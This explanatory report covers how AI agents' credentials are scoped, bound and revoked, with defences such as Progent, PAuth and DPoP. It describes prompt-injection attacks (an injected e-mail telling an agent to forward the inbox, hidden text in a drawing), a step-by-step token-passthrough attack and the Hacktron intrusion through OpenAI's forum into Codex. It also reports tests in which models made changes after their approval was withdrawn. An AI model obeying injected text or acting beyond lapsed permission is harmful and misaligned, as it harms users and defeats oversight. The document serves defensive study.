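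Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a working check should produce zero. Deciding what each task should allow is harder, and in this study the researcher listed those permissions by hand. The main test recorded whether the models carried on safely after a refusal, not whether they finished their tasks. Qwen3 carried on safely every time, and Mistral 7B did so in about 54% of attempts with the plain scoped token.

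A smaller test, which did score task completion, used six tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks that contain prompt injections. By AgentDojo's scoring, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and in none of 24 with the narrow one. The model completed its task in five of the broad-token runs and six of the narrow-token runs. Even without an attack, it completed only nine of 24 with each token, so the test is weak evidence about whether narrow permissions interfere with useful work.

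In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model write an agent's permissions. Their system sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule can name a tool and restrict its arguments, for instance by allowing Slack messages to only one person. The model writes the first rules from the user's request, before any outside text reaches it, and may propose changes as the agent learns more.

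In Progent's running example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an e-mail. The first rule allows the agent only to search for that e-mail. The agent finds the list, which calls for posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send e-mail, so Progent blocks the call and the agent goes on to post the summary.

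The attacker's e-mail might also persuade the model to propose a rule for sending mail. The revised version of Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If P is the current set of rules and P′ the proposed one, the solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows. The formula holds if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones forbade, and Progent then applies them automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, from a person or from a setting that somebody chose in advance.

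When GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote the rules, Progent lowered the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded in Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

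These tests approved every proposed change automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver stopped none of the attacks. The low rates come from the model writing good rules. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. The rate fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first rules and each expansion, but that test assumed the reviewer understood security and would reject an attacker's address.

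*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The warning seems to concern an earlier version; in the revised one, someone has to approve any loosening, though a mistaken approval would bring the problem back. When Shi and colleagues attacked the step that updates the rules, with every change approved, the attack success rate rose only slightly.

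Progent was designed to control agents, and it does much less against token theft. It checks tool calls before they go to the outside service. A thief who copies the token a tool uses can send requests straight to that service, where Progent's rules don't apply.

PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, has each service check the agent's calls. It sends the user's signed task to every service involved, where a language model translates the task into a short program and ordinary software uses that program to determine which calls to accept. Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account if the card balance is above $1,000. Citi's server reports a balance of $1,200 and signs both the figure and a record of its origin. The agent passes this to Chase, whose server checks the signature, divides by four and accepts a transfer of $300 to the card. If the agent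 requests $301 or names a different recipient, Chase asks the user.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth asked the user about all 634 calls, which Sharma and colleagues count as blocking them. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question, and all 100 did once the researchers had filled in missing details. For example, one task originally told the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary" Slack channels, and the rewritten version gave her name and listed the channels.

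The figure of 100 measures whether the services accepted the right calls, not whether an agent would have chosen them. The researchers also wrote the 634 departures themselves, so nobody tried to find a task that the language model would translate wrongly. Two of them checked the translations for all 100 tasks by hand and found them correct. Sharma and colleagues expect translation errors to lead mostly to extra questions, because PAuth refuses anything its rules don't cover.

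PAuth requires much more of services than Progent does. Each service has to run a language model, which cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task in the tests. It also has to read the user's whole task, so in the example Chase learns that its customer is paying a quarter of a Citi balance. For websites that won't change, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted go-between that holds the user's OAuth tokens and does the checking. A thief who broke into the go-between could steal those tokens.

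### What approvals cost

Narrower permissions block legitimate work more often, and the agent must then give up or interrupt its user. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't realistically check a stream of low-level calls, so they turn on automatic approval and lose the protection. In their benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks took at least three tool calls and 26 took at least five. A user approving every call would also have to judge intermediate figures, such as an account balance that the task never mentioned.

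PAuth reduces the number of questions by having the user approve the whole task once. This works well for precise instructions, but people often give vague ones, and 29 of the 100 original tasks led to another question. Sharma and colleagues propose that the agent first fill in the missing details, then show the user the expanded instructions with its additions highlighted. The user then reads one text instead of several prompts, but still has to read it carefully.

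Progent needs approval only for changes that widen the rules, which made up 6% of the changes on AgentDojo. The number of approval requests depends on how much the agents do. At that rate, if a company's agents carried out 1,000 tasks a day with two proposed changes each, its staff would receive 120 requests a day. The company could approve some changes in advance, such as those for tools that read only trusted local data.

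An agent can also work around a refusal without involving anyone. By default, when Progent blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent and suggests trying another tool or argument. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest attack rate of Progent's automatic settings. It would also have stopped the agent with the to-do list right after it found the list, because the rules for reading mail and posting to Slack were both expansions.

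Narrow tokens add little computing overhead. In Hagverdiyev's main test, they never caused the refusal of a request that the task permitted. Requests took about two milliseconds with either a broad token or a plain scoped one, and 14 to 24 milliseconds with the separate policy program. These timings are only a rough guide because they were measured locally on different mixtures of requests.

None of the three experiments measured how real users respond to the prompts. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user and a careful one, and the attack rates on AgentDojo differed by only one percentage point. That is encouraging, but the gap depends on how often the model proposes a bad rule, so a weaker model or a cleverer attack could widen it. A mistaken approval also does more damage if it stays in force after the task that prompted it.

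### Harm within the permitted scope

In a pilot for Hagverdiyev's study, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. Its permission allowed payments to that recipient, so it covered both requests. A list of allowed actions doesn't record what an agent has already done. To enforce a limit across requests, the service would have to keep a count or a running total for the whole task. Surapani and colleagues call such limits aggregation bounds and rank them among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

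Other harmful actions fall within a permission because recognizing them as harmful takes judgement. If Omar's agent proposes a fix with a security flaw in it, the installation token works as the company intended, and only a reviewer can catch the flaw. An attacker can also steer an AI travel agent toward one of several hotels that meet the user's request. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this sort out of their AgentDojo tests because Progent can't prevent them.

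A thief with a stolen token can do anything its legitimate holder could do with it. When the Salesloft thieves exported Cloudflare's support cases in about three minutes, Salesforce accepted the requests, so the Drift credential must have covered those records. If Drift didn't need support cases, a narrower permission could have kept the thieves out of them. If it did, permission to read one case would also have allowed the thieves to read them all. A cap on records exported per hour would have slowed the thieves, but Cloudflare would have had to raise it for any large export of its own.

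## Limiting where and by whom a token can be used

Scope restricts what a thief can do with a stolen token, but the thief may still try it at several services and from any computer. An audience restriction makes the token usable only at the intended service, and a sender constraint makes it usable only by someone who has the rightful client's private key.

### The audience check

Ana, the architect's employee, has connected an AI assistant to her firm's document service. The assistant's access token may be a signed text in a format called JSON Web Token, which the document service can read:

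```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.documents.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "client_id": "assistant-42",
  "aud": "https://api.documents.example",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "exp": 1790812800
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the authorization server that issued the token, `sub` the user, `client_id` the application that received the token, and `aud` the audience. The `exp` field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is midnight UTC on 1 October 2026.

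The document service verifies the signature, which shows that nobody has altered the token's text. It also checks that the token came from an issuer it trusts, that the token hasn't expired and that its own address appears in `aud`. Then it checks that the scope covers the request. Other tokens are random strings with no readable contents, so the service has to get the same details from the authorization server.

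The audience check matters most when several services trust the same authorization server. Suppose Ana's firm uses one login for its payroll service and its staff suggestion board. A token for the board has a genuine signature, and payroll trusts the issuer. If payroll doesn't check the audience, anyone who breaks into the board can use Ana's token to read her payslips. The scope may not prevent this, because a general permission such as `read` can exist at both services. RFC 9700, the current best-practice standard for OAuth security, therefore requires services to check the audience on every request and refuse tokens meant for another service.

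The authorization server can fill in the audience correctly only if it knows where the client wants to use the token. RFC 8707, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020), defines a parameter for this, called `resource`. Ana's assistant adds the following line when it sends her browser to log in, and again when it requests the token:

```
resource=https://api.documents.example
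```

The authorization server can then issue a token for that address alone, or return an error if it doesn't recognise the address. One approval can still cover several services. The assistant lists them all at login, then uses its refresh token to request a separate access token for each, so a thief who copies one access token gets into only one service.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to use `resource` in both requests to name the MCP server they want to reach. It notes that the parameter helps only when the authorization server supports it. An older authorization server may ignore the parameter and issue a token with no audience. An MCP server that checks the audience would have to refuse that token, leaving its customers unable to connect, so its developers may be tempted to drop the check.

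Many developers apparently still omit both the parameter, which MCP has required since June 2025, and the check on the server. This claim comes from WorkOS (2026), which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells login software, but measurements of live servers also show poor security.

Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*, a German press release, summarises a study published in May 2026 by researchers at Fudan University. They found 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, of which 3,233 (about 41%) offered their tools to anyone without a login. They also examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Most of those servers had faults in Dynamic Client Registration, which MCP has since deprecated. The summary doesn't report how many servers failed to check a token's audience.

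### When a tool server forwards a token

An MCP server often has to call other services to answer a request. Tabata describes deployments in which one user's request involves several MCP servers and authorization servers, with databases and outside applications behind them. The simplest server would forward whatever token it receives to the next service, but MCP forbids this practice, which is called token passthrough.

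Suppose Ana's firm uses a drawing checker, an MCP server that reads building plans from the document service and looks for missing measurements. The document service accepts requests only from the network addresses of approved partners, including the checker's. The checker forwards every token it receives.

1. Ana once connected a photo-printing application, also an approved partner, to her documents. Thieves break into it and copy its token. The token's audience is the document service.
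2. The thieves send the token to the document service from their own computer. The service refuses because it doesn't recognise their address.
3. They send the same token to the drawing checker and ask for all of Ana's plans.
4. The checker doesn't look at the audience. It forwards the token to the document service.
5. The document service receives a genuine token with the right audience from an approved address. It returns the plans, and the checker passes them to the thieves.

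The checker became a confused deputy because it used its approved address for people who had no right to it. The document service checked the audience in step 5, and the token passed. Under MCP's rules, the checker should have stopped the request in step 4, because `aud` contained the document service's address instead of the checker's.

Forwarding a token is risky even if no one steals it. If Ana's assistant sends the checker a token that opens her documents, a dishonest employee at the checker's company can use that token directly for anything it permits. Those requests would appear in the document service's log as the assistant's, because the token contains the assistant's `client_id`. As TinyFish, a software company, explains in its newsletter, MCP requires a separate token for each hop, so the checker needs its own token for the document service.

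Giving the checker its own token can make it a confused deputy in another way. If that token opens all the firm's files, a colleague of Ana's who has no access to a confidential project could ask the checker for the project's plans and receive them. To prevent this, the checker would have to look up the colleague's access rights before answering, or obtain a token limited to those rights.

Glama's *ADR-005* is a design document for an existing MCP server for Nextcloud, a file-sharing program. The server had two components for checking tokens, neither of which complied with the rules, and its developers decided to replace both with one that checks each token's audience. They also decided to remove passthrough entirely and to accept any breaking change this required until a fix arrived in the code library they depended on.

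The new design has two modes. In one, the server accepts tokens issued for more than one audience. In the other, it exchanges the incoming token for a new one. The first mode is simpler to run, but a thief who steals a token from the MCP server can also use it at Nextcloud. In the second, the token that the user's application sends works only at the MCP server.

### The OpenAI forum tokens

OpenAI's public discussion forum runs on Discourse, and the company that makes Discourse hosts the forum. Users can log in with their OpenAI accounts. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI tested what that login could give access to. They report in *Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026) that they gained control of the forum on 25 July through a flaw in its software. They made the case public in September.

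On the forum's server, the researchers could read the tokens of people who had logged in. According to Mint, which carried a Wall Street Journal report on the intrusion, the researchers were surprised that the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to GitHub. The researchers used that employee's Codex to open a pull request in `openai/openai`, a private repository. The pull request, which nobody accepted, proposed adding their team's name to a documentation file.

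People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the newspaper that the repository contains the company's algorithmic secrets, but probably not its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Jaiswal and colleagues write that they might have been able to reach other services employees had connected, such as Slack and e-mail. OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), an automated summary of a trade-press report, mentions no confirmed access to Slack messages.

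According to the researchers, GitHub received its requests from the employee's Codex, which the employee had authorised, so GitHub would have had no reason to refuse them. An audience check at GitHub would not have helped. ChatGPT was the place to stop the intruders, before a forum login gave them an account with its connectors attached.

The researchers first reported their findings to OpenAI on the morning of 25 July. They then entered the employee's account to show what the flaw allowed, and stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC. OpenAI confirmed a fix that evening, roughly 14 hours after the first report. It later paid them $6,500 and said the award was for the fault on its own side, because its reward programme excluded testing of the hosted forum.

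OpenAI described two separate problems, one in Discourse and one in its own systems. In the statement Mint quotes, the company said it had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Its review of GitHub found "limited reads" of code changes and of metadata about the private repositories. This is consistent with the researchers' account that they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data.

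The statement doesn't explain why ChatGPT accepted the tokens. ChatGPT may have failed to check the tokens' audience, or the login system may have issued tokens to the forum that were also meant to work at ChatGPT and so would have passed the check. OpenAI's reference to permissions fits the second explanation somewhat better but isn't conclusive.

*Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) relays Hacktron's view that breaking into any other service that used the same login as the forum would have had the same result. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the login system also managed employees' access to sensitive internal systems, though it misdates the events to June.

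A forum needs to know little more than who is logging in. OpenAI now has a separate feature for partner websites, "Sign in with ChatGPT", which shares only the user's name, e-mail address and profile picture, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers*. If the forum's token had been limited to that information, the researchers could have identified an employee but could not have used the employee's Codex.

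### Tying a token to a private key

The Salesloft thieves stole Salesforce tokens and used them at Salesforce. An audience check can't stop this, because it only rejects tokens sent to the wrong service. Sender-constrained tokens could have stopped it, provided the thieves had not also obtained the private key needed to use them.

A key pair consists of a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to verify them. RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), usually called DPoP, has the client sign a short statement for every request. For Ana's assistant it works as follows:

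1. The assistant's server generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When it requests an access token, it also sends a proof, which is a small signed text containing the public key.
3. The authorization server verifies the signature. It puts a hash of the public key in the access token, in a field called `cnf` (for "confirmation").
4. For each request to the document service, the assistant signs a new proof. It sends this in a header of its own, alongside the access token.
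5. The document service verifies the proof's signature and compares a hash of the public key with the one in the token. It also checks that the proof belongs to this request. If anything differs, it refuses.

The signed part of a proof for reading file 17 might contain:

```json
{
  "jti": "k7Qm2xW9",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://api.documents.example/files/17",
  "iat": 1790809200,
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
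}
```

The `htm` field gives the type of request, here a read, `htu` gives the address, and `iat` gives the time of signing. The hash in `ath` ties the proof to one access token, so a proof made for another token won't work.

A thief who copies the access token from a log or a database can't use it alone, because the thief can't sign a proof. A thief who captures a complete request also has a valid proof, but it works only for file 17 and only for a short time. The document service can further limit reuse by recording each proof's unique identifier, `jti`, and rejecting any proof whose identifier is already recorded.

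An intruder who briefly controls the assistant's server might sign many proofs with future dates and use them after losing access. To prevent this, the document service can periodically supply a new random value, which the intruder can't predict, and require every new proof to include it.

RFC 8705 (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) describes the older method, mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections. Normally only the website presents a certificate, a signed file containing its public key. With mutual TLS the client presents one too, and proves while the connection is being set up that it holds the matching private key:

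1. The assistant's server connects to the authorization server with its certificate and requests a token.
2. The authorization server puts a hash of the certificate in the token's `cnf` field.
3. The assistant's server connects to the document service with the same certificate.
4. The document service compares the certificate's hash with the one in the token, and refuses the request if they differ.

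Mutual TLS needs no signature for each request, because the client proves possession of the key once for the whole connection. But many companies decrypt incoming connections at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among several servers. The load balancer must then pass on the client's certificate in a way nobody can forge. Browsers also handle client certificates awkwardly. DPoP avoids both problems by sending its proofs in an ordinary header, but developers have to write code to create and check them.

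Neither method helps much against someone who can use the private key:

| What the attacker has | With a bearer token | With a sender-constrained token |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Can use it from any computer | Cannot use it |
| Copies of the token and the private key | Can use it from any computer | Can use it from any computer |
| Control of the client's machine, with the key locked in a security chip | Can copy the token and use it elsewhere | Can use it only through that machine |
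| A prompt injection that misleads the agent | The agent sends the harmful request | The agent sends the harmful request |

A security chip signs whatever the machine sends it but never releases the key, so an intruder can use the key only while on the machine, though exporting Cloudflare's support cases took only a few minutes. The chip also doesn't stop a misled agent from using a token, because the agent is still the rightful client, as in Hagverdiyev's experiment.

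It is hard to judge how much DPoP would have helped Salesloft's customers. An intruder who copied only the database of Drift's tokens could not have used them, but the thieves had entered Drift's cloud environment, where the software also needed access to the signing key. If the key had been in a hardware module, the thieves would have had to send every request through Drift's systems until someone shut them out. An AI vendor can use one key for all its customers' tokens, so protecting that key is much easier than hiding every token from the software that uses it.

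In the OpenAI case, a sender constraint would have added little protection if the forum held the key, because the researchers controlled the forum's server and could have used it to sign proofs for ChatGPT. Tokens valid only at the forum would still have protected ChatGPT.

### Advice and adoption

In RFC 9700, Lodderstedt and colleagues say access tokens "should" be protected with DPoP or mutual TLS, and in such standards "should" allows exceptions for good reasons. They are stricter about refresh tokens when an application can't keep a client secret, as with an app on a phone. The authorization server must then either tie the refresh token to a key or replace it at each use.

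Some systems require sender-constrained tokens. FAPI 2.0, a stricter version of OAuth designed for banking and other sensitive data, requires DPoP or mutual TLS. The AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky runs on, requires DPoP. MCP's ordinary authorization flow still relies on bearer tokens, which the client must send with every request, according to TinyFish.

An AI vendor can't introduce sender-constrained tokens alone. The authorization server has to put the hash in the token, and the service that receives the token has to check it. If Ana's assistant connects to 20 services and 15 of them issue only bearer tokens, a thief who copies the vendor's database can still use the tokens for those 15. A service that switches entirely to sender-constrained tokens would cut off every application that can't yet sign proofs. It can accept both kinds for a while, but older applications remain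 exposed in the meantime.

### Exchanging a token and naming the agent

The drawing checker needs a token for the document service that reflects Ana's rights. RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), lets it request one without sending Ana back to the login page. The assistant first calls the checker with a token whose audience is the checker. The checker identifies itself to the authorization server and sends a request such as this:

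```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=TOKEN_RECEIVED_FROM_ASSISTANT
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
resource=https://api.documents.example
scope=files.read
```

The authorization server verifies the old token and decides whether the checker may act for Ana at the document service. If so, it issues a new token with the document service as its audience, so the checker never needs a token that gives access to everyone's files.

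The new token can present the checker in two ways. With impersonation, the token contains Ana's name in `sub` and no mention of the checker as the party acting for her. The document service treats the checker as Ana and may record its requests as hers. With delegation, the token identifies both of them:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.documents.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://api.documents.example",
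  "scope": "files.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "drawing-checker",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant-42"
    }
  }
}
```

Ana's rights still apply. The outer `act` field ("actor") identifies the checker as the program now using them, and the inner `act` field records that the request came through her assistant. Under RFC 8693, the document service may base its decision on Ana and the checker, but the inner field serves only as a history.

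The document service can then let Ana delete a file in her browser but refuse the same request from an agent acting for her. After a break-in at the checker, the service can refuse every token that lists the checker as an actor, while Ana and her other applications continue to work. An investigator can also separate what Ana did from what her agents did. With impersonation tokens, the investigator might have to ask her which of 300 downloads were hers.

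Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should never grow as it passes along such a chain. If Ana let her assistant read two folders, the checker should get access to those two at most. Token exchange doesn't guarantee this, because the authorization server's rules determine what the new token permits. A badly configured server could accept a token for two folders and return one that covers all of her folders.

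Delegation also doesn't record what prompted a request. A drawing might contain hidden text instructing the checker to fetch Ana's salary letter, and the resulting token would look the same as if she had requested the letter herself. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep separate records of who passed authority to whom and where the content that influenced the agent came from. They want the authorization decision to use both.

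A thief who takes over the checker can exchange the tokens that arrive there, as the checker does. But the exchange limits the thief to users whose assistants call the checker during the takeover or whose unexpired tokens the checker has kept. It also lets the authorization server notice an unusual number of requests.

### What each credential proves

Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether the request is allowed. They argue that a service needs to know more than which credential it has received. It should also know whose authority the agent is using, for what task, and through which chain of delegation. Applied to the credentials described so far, those questions give the following comparison:

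| Credential | What the service can conclude | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The sender has a secret belonging to a certain account | Whether the sender is the rightful holder, and which user or task the request serves |
| Bearer token with an audience | The authorization server issued it for this service, with these permissions | Whether the sender is the client that received it |
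| Sender-constrained token | The sender can also use the client's private key | Whether an intruder or a misled agent is operating the client |
| Workload identity | A platform vouches for the program that is running | Which user and task the program is acting for |
| Delegated token | Whose rights apply and which agent is using them | Whether the user wanted this particular action |

A program can combine these properties by proving its workload identity to the authorization server, exchanging a user's token for a delegated one, and having the new token tied to the program's private key. The service that receives the token can then identify the user, the agent and the intended audience, and reject a copy sent from another machine. However, it still can't distinguish a sensible request from one caused by instructions an attacker planted in a drawing.

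### Official work on agent identity

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, to the agents they run. NIST invited comments until 2 April on questions such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how systems should handle delegation from a user, and how an organisation can trace an agent's actions back to a person. The concept paper imposes no requirements on AI developers.

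NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in the same month, whose aims include research on agent security and identity.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, has also drafted a way to carry a user's identity and permissions between organisations that run separate authorization servers. The drawing checker would need something like this if its own company ran its login and another company ran the login for the documents. Otherwise, the document service's authorization server would have no basis for trusting a token signed by the checker's authorization server, and Ana would have to log in and approve the second connection herself.

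## Expiry, rotation and revocation

Scopes, audiences and private keys limit what a thief can do with a token, while expiry and revocation limit how long the thief can use it. The issuer sets the expiry time in advance, but revocation has to wait until someone notices the theft. Even then, an unexpired token may keep working until the service that accepts it is notified of the revocation.

### How long a stolen token works

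Four quantities determine the exposure, which is the time a stolen token works for the thief:

- L is the token's lifetime.
- a is its age when the thief copies it.
- D is the time from the theft until someone detects it.
- R is the time from detection until revocation takes effect.

Suppose Ana's assistant has an access token that lasts 60 minutes, and a thief copies it when it is 20 minutes old. The document service may check tokens offline, which means that it verifies the signature and the expiry time without contacting the authorization server. It then never hears about a revocation, and the token works for the rest of its life:

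exposure = L − a = 60 − 20 = 40 minutes

Detecting the theft after one minute wouldn't shorten the time the stolen token works. To end access sooner, the document service would have to block Ana's account or stop trusting the key that signed the token, which would also disable other users' tokens signed with it.

If the document service instead asks the authorization server about each token, revocation can end the exposure early:

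exposure = min(L − a, D + R)

If the firm detects the theft in 10 minutes and revokes the token 5 minutes later, the thief can use it for 15 minutes. If detection takes five days, the thief can use the token for 40 minutes, until it expires.

A thief with a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, so the lifetime of any one of them hardly matters. Unless the refresh token itself expires, it works for D + R. Where services check access tokens offline, the thief can fetch a last one just before the revocation and use it for its full lifetime:

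exposure ≤ D + R + L

| What the thief copied | Detected in 10 minutes, revoked in 5 | Detected in 5 days, revoked in 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Access token, checked offline | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Access token, checked with the issuer | 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Refresh token, access tokens checked with the issuer | 15 minutes | 121 hours |
| Refresh token, access tokens checked offline | Up to 75 minutes | Up to 122 hours |

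A stolen API key with no expiry date also remains usable for D + R. Cutting the lifetime of access tokens from 60 minutes to 10 would barely change the 122 hours, so a vendor that stores refresh tokens gains more from faster detection.

Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) relays a case from Microsoft in which an attacker's AI agent went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to stealing data in five minutes. Hardly any practical token lifetime is short enough to prevent that, but a one-hour token is useless to an attacker who finds it in a public repository the day after someone committed it.

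### Revocation and introspection

RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for revocation, gives an application a way to cancel its own tokens. The assistant's server identifies itself to the authorization server and sends:

```
POST /revoke
token=TOKEN_TO_CANCEL
token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

When the application sends a revocation request, the authorization server invalidates the refresh token and, if it can, the access tokens that came from the same approval. It reports success even if the token was already invalid. An administrator at Ana's firm can't use this request because it comes from the application, so they have to remove the assistant in the document service's own settings.

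The document service can learn of the revocation through introspection, which RFC 7662 defines. It sends the token it has received to the authorization server, which might answer:

```json
{
  "active": true,
  "client_id": "assistant-42",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "exp": 1790812800
}
```

The answer for a revoked or expired token is just `"active": false`. The document service must also identify itself, so that thieves can't use the same address to test stolen tokens.

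Many services save each answer for a while to avoid asking again. If the document service keeps answers for five minutes, a revoked token may keep working for that long, which adds to R. Issuers can also add delays. Rankiteo's *OpenAI Codex Authentication Tokens Stolen in codexui-android npm Supply Chain Attack* cites unnamed researchers who found that deleted Google API keys kept working for up to 23 minutes. This report is second-hand, but developers can quickly check for a delay by testing an old key after deleting it.

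### Refresh token rotation

With refresh token rotation, each refresh token works once. The authorization server replaces it whenever the application uses it, and treats a second use as a sign of theft:

1. Ana approves the assistant. The authorization server issues an access token and refresh token 1, and starts a record of every refresh token that descends from her approval.
2. A thief copies refresh token 1 from the assistant's database.
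3. The thief uses it before the assistant does. The authorization server gives the thief a new access token and refresh token 2, and marks token 1 as used.
4. The assistant's access token expires, so the assistant sends refresh token 1.
5. The authorization server sees that someone has already used token 1. It can't tell which sender is the thief, so it revokes every refresh token descended from Ana's approval, including token 2.
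6. The assistant asks Ana to log in again. She can, and the thief can't.

If the assistant refreshes first, the thief's attempt sets off the same alarm. For an assistant that refreshes every hour, D is therefore at most about an hour and R is close to zero. Exposure falls from 122 hours to about two, even when access tokens are checked offline.

The alarm goes off only if both the thief and the assistant use the refresh token. If Ana is on leave and her assistant makes no requests, the thief can keep refreshing until she returns. A thief who can still read the assistant's database can also avoid the alarm by copying each new access token without using the refresh tokens.

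False alarms are also possible. If the network fails after the authorization server issues token 2 but before the assistant saves it, the assistant retries with token 1 and locks Ana out. To prevent this, some authorization servers let a token be reused for a few seconds after its first use, but a thief can also use it during that time.

### The price of short lifetimes

Shorter token lifetimes put more load on the authorization server. If an AI vendor has 20,000 active connections to one document service, the server handles about 6 renewals a second with one-hour access tokens and about 67 with five-minute tokens. Introspection can add even more load, because an agent that reads 300 files may trigger 300 checks.

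Shorter token lifetimes also mean that an outage at the issuer affects clients sooner. If the authorization server goes down for 30 minutes, about half of the one-hour tokens expire during the outage, assuming their ages are evenly spread, while all the five-minute tokens expire within the first five minutes. A service that relies on introspection and has no cached responses has to refuse everyone immediately.

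A three-week training run that uses one-hour tokens needs about 500 of them, one after another. A program that fetches a token only when it starts will fail after an hour, and one that fails to renew its token while saving a checkpoint can lose all the work since the previous checkpoint. Engineers may be tempted to give the run a key that lasts a month. Workload identity avoids the need for such a key by letting the job request new credentials as it runs, although a thief who controls the machine can request them too.

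### Permission that lapses before the agent acts

A token can remain valid after someone withdraws permission for a particular action. Suppose a manager approves a deployment, then changes her mind during the ten minutes the agent spends preparing it. The service still goes ahead with the deployment, because the agent's token hasn't expired and the software hasn't changed.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which means checking an agent's approval in the same step that makes its change permanent. The approval must still be in force and cover exactly that action. The facts it relied on must still hold, any steps it was waiting for must be complete, and the work the action belongs to must not have been cancelled.

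A single approval has to meet all these conditions. Suppose someone approves version 7 of a support ticket (approval 3). The ticket is then updated to version 8, and someone approves that version (approval 4) but later withdraws the approval. A program that checks each condition separately could find that approval 3 is live and that approval 4 is for the current version, and then make a change that no live approval covers.

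Santos-Grueiro found 17 published and fixed security flaws of this general kind in the AI agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover. In the other five, the product kept relying on an approval after the facts had changed, as when OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten since the user approved it. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the collection can't show how common such flaws are across products.

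He then tested five models on 18 invented tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the test software withdrew the approval or altered one of the facts. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task anyway, without authority, on services that didn't recheck:

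| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused some of its runs as possible cyberattacks. The first column overstates how careless the models were, because in 22 of the 36 runs their ordinary tools couldn't have revealed the change. In the 14 where they could have, GPT still made an unauthorised change 8 times and Sonnet 9 times. The status tool helped GPT because GPT checked it after the change in 34 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet.

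Services that rechecked the approval as they made each change made no unauthorized changes. This follows from the design, because the scoring used the same rule as the service. More encouragingly, these services refused no legitimate changes in the undisturbed runs. In a separate coding test with GPT, Fable and Sonnet, a service without the check published all 12 updates whose approval was no longer valid. With the check, it published none, and in 11 of the 12 cases the agent published to a separately approved test site instead, as its instructions suggested.

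Ordinary benchmarks may not detect when an agent acts after its permission has been withdrawn. In three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent changed a customer's record. The official scorer gave full credit for every unauthorised change because it checks only the final database.

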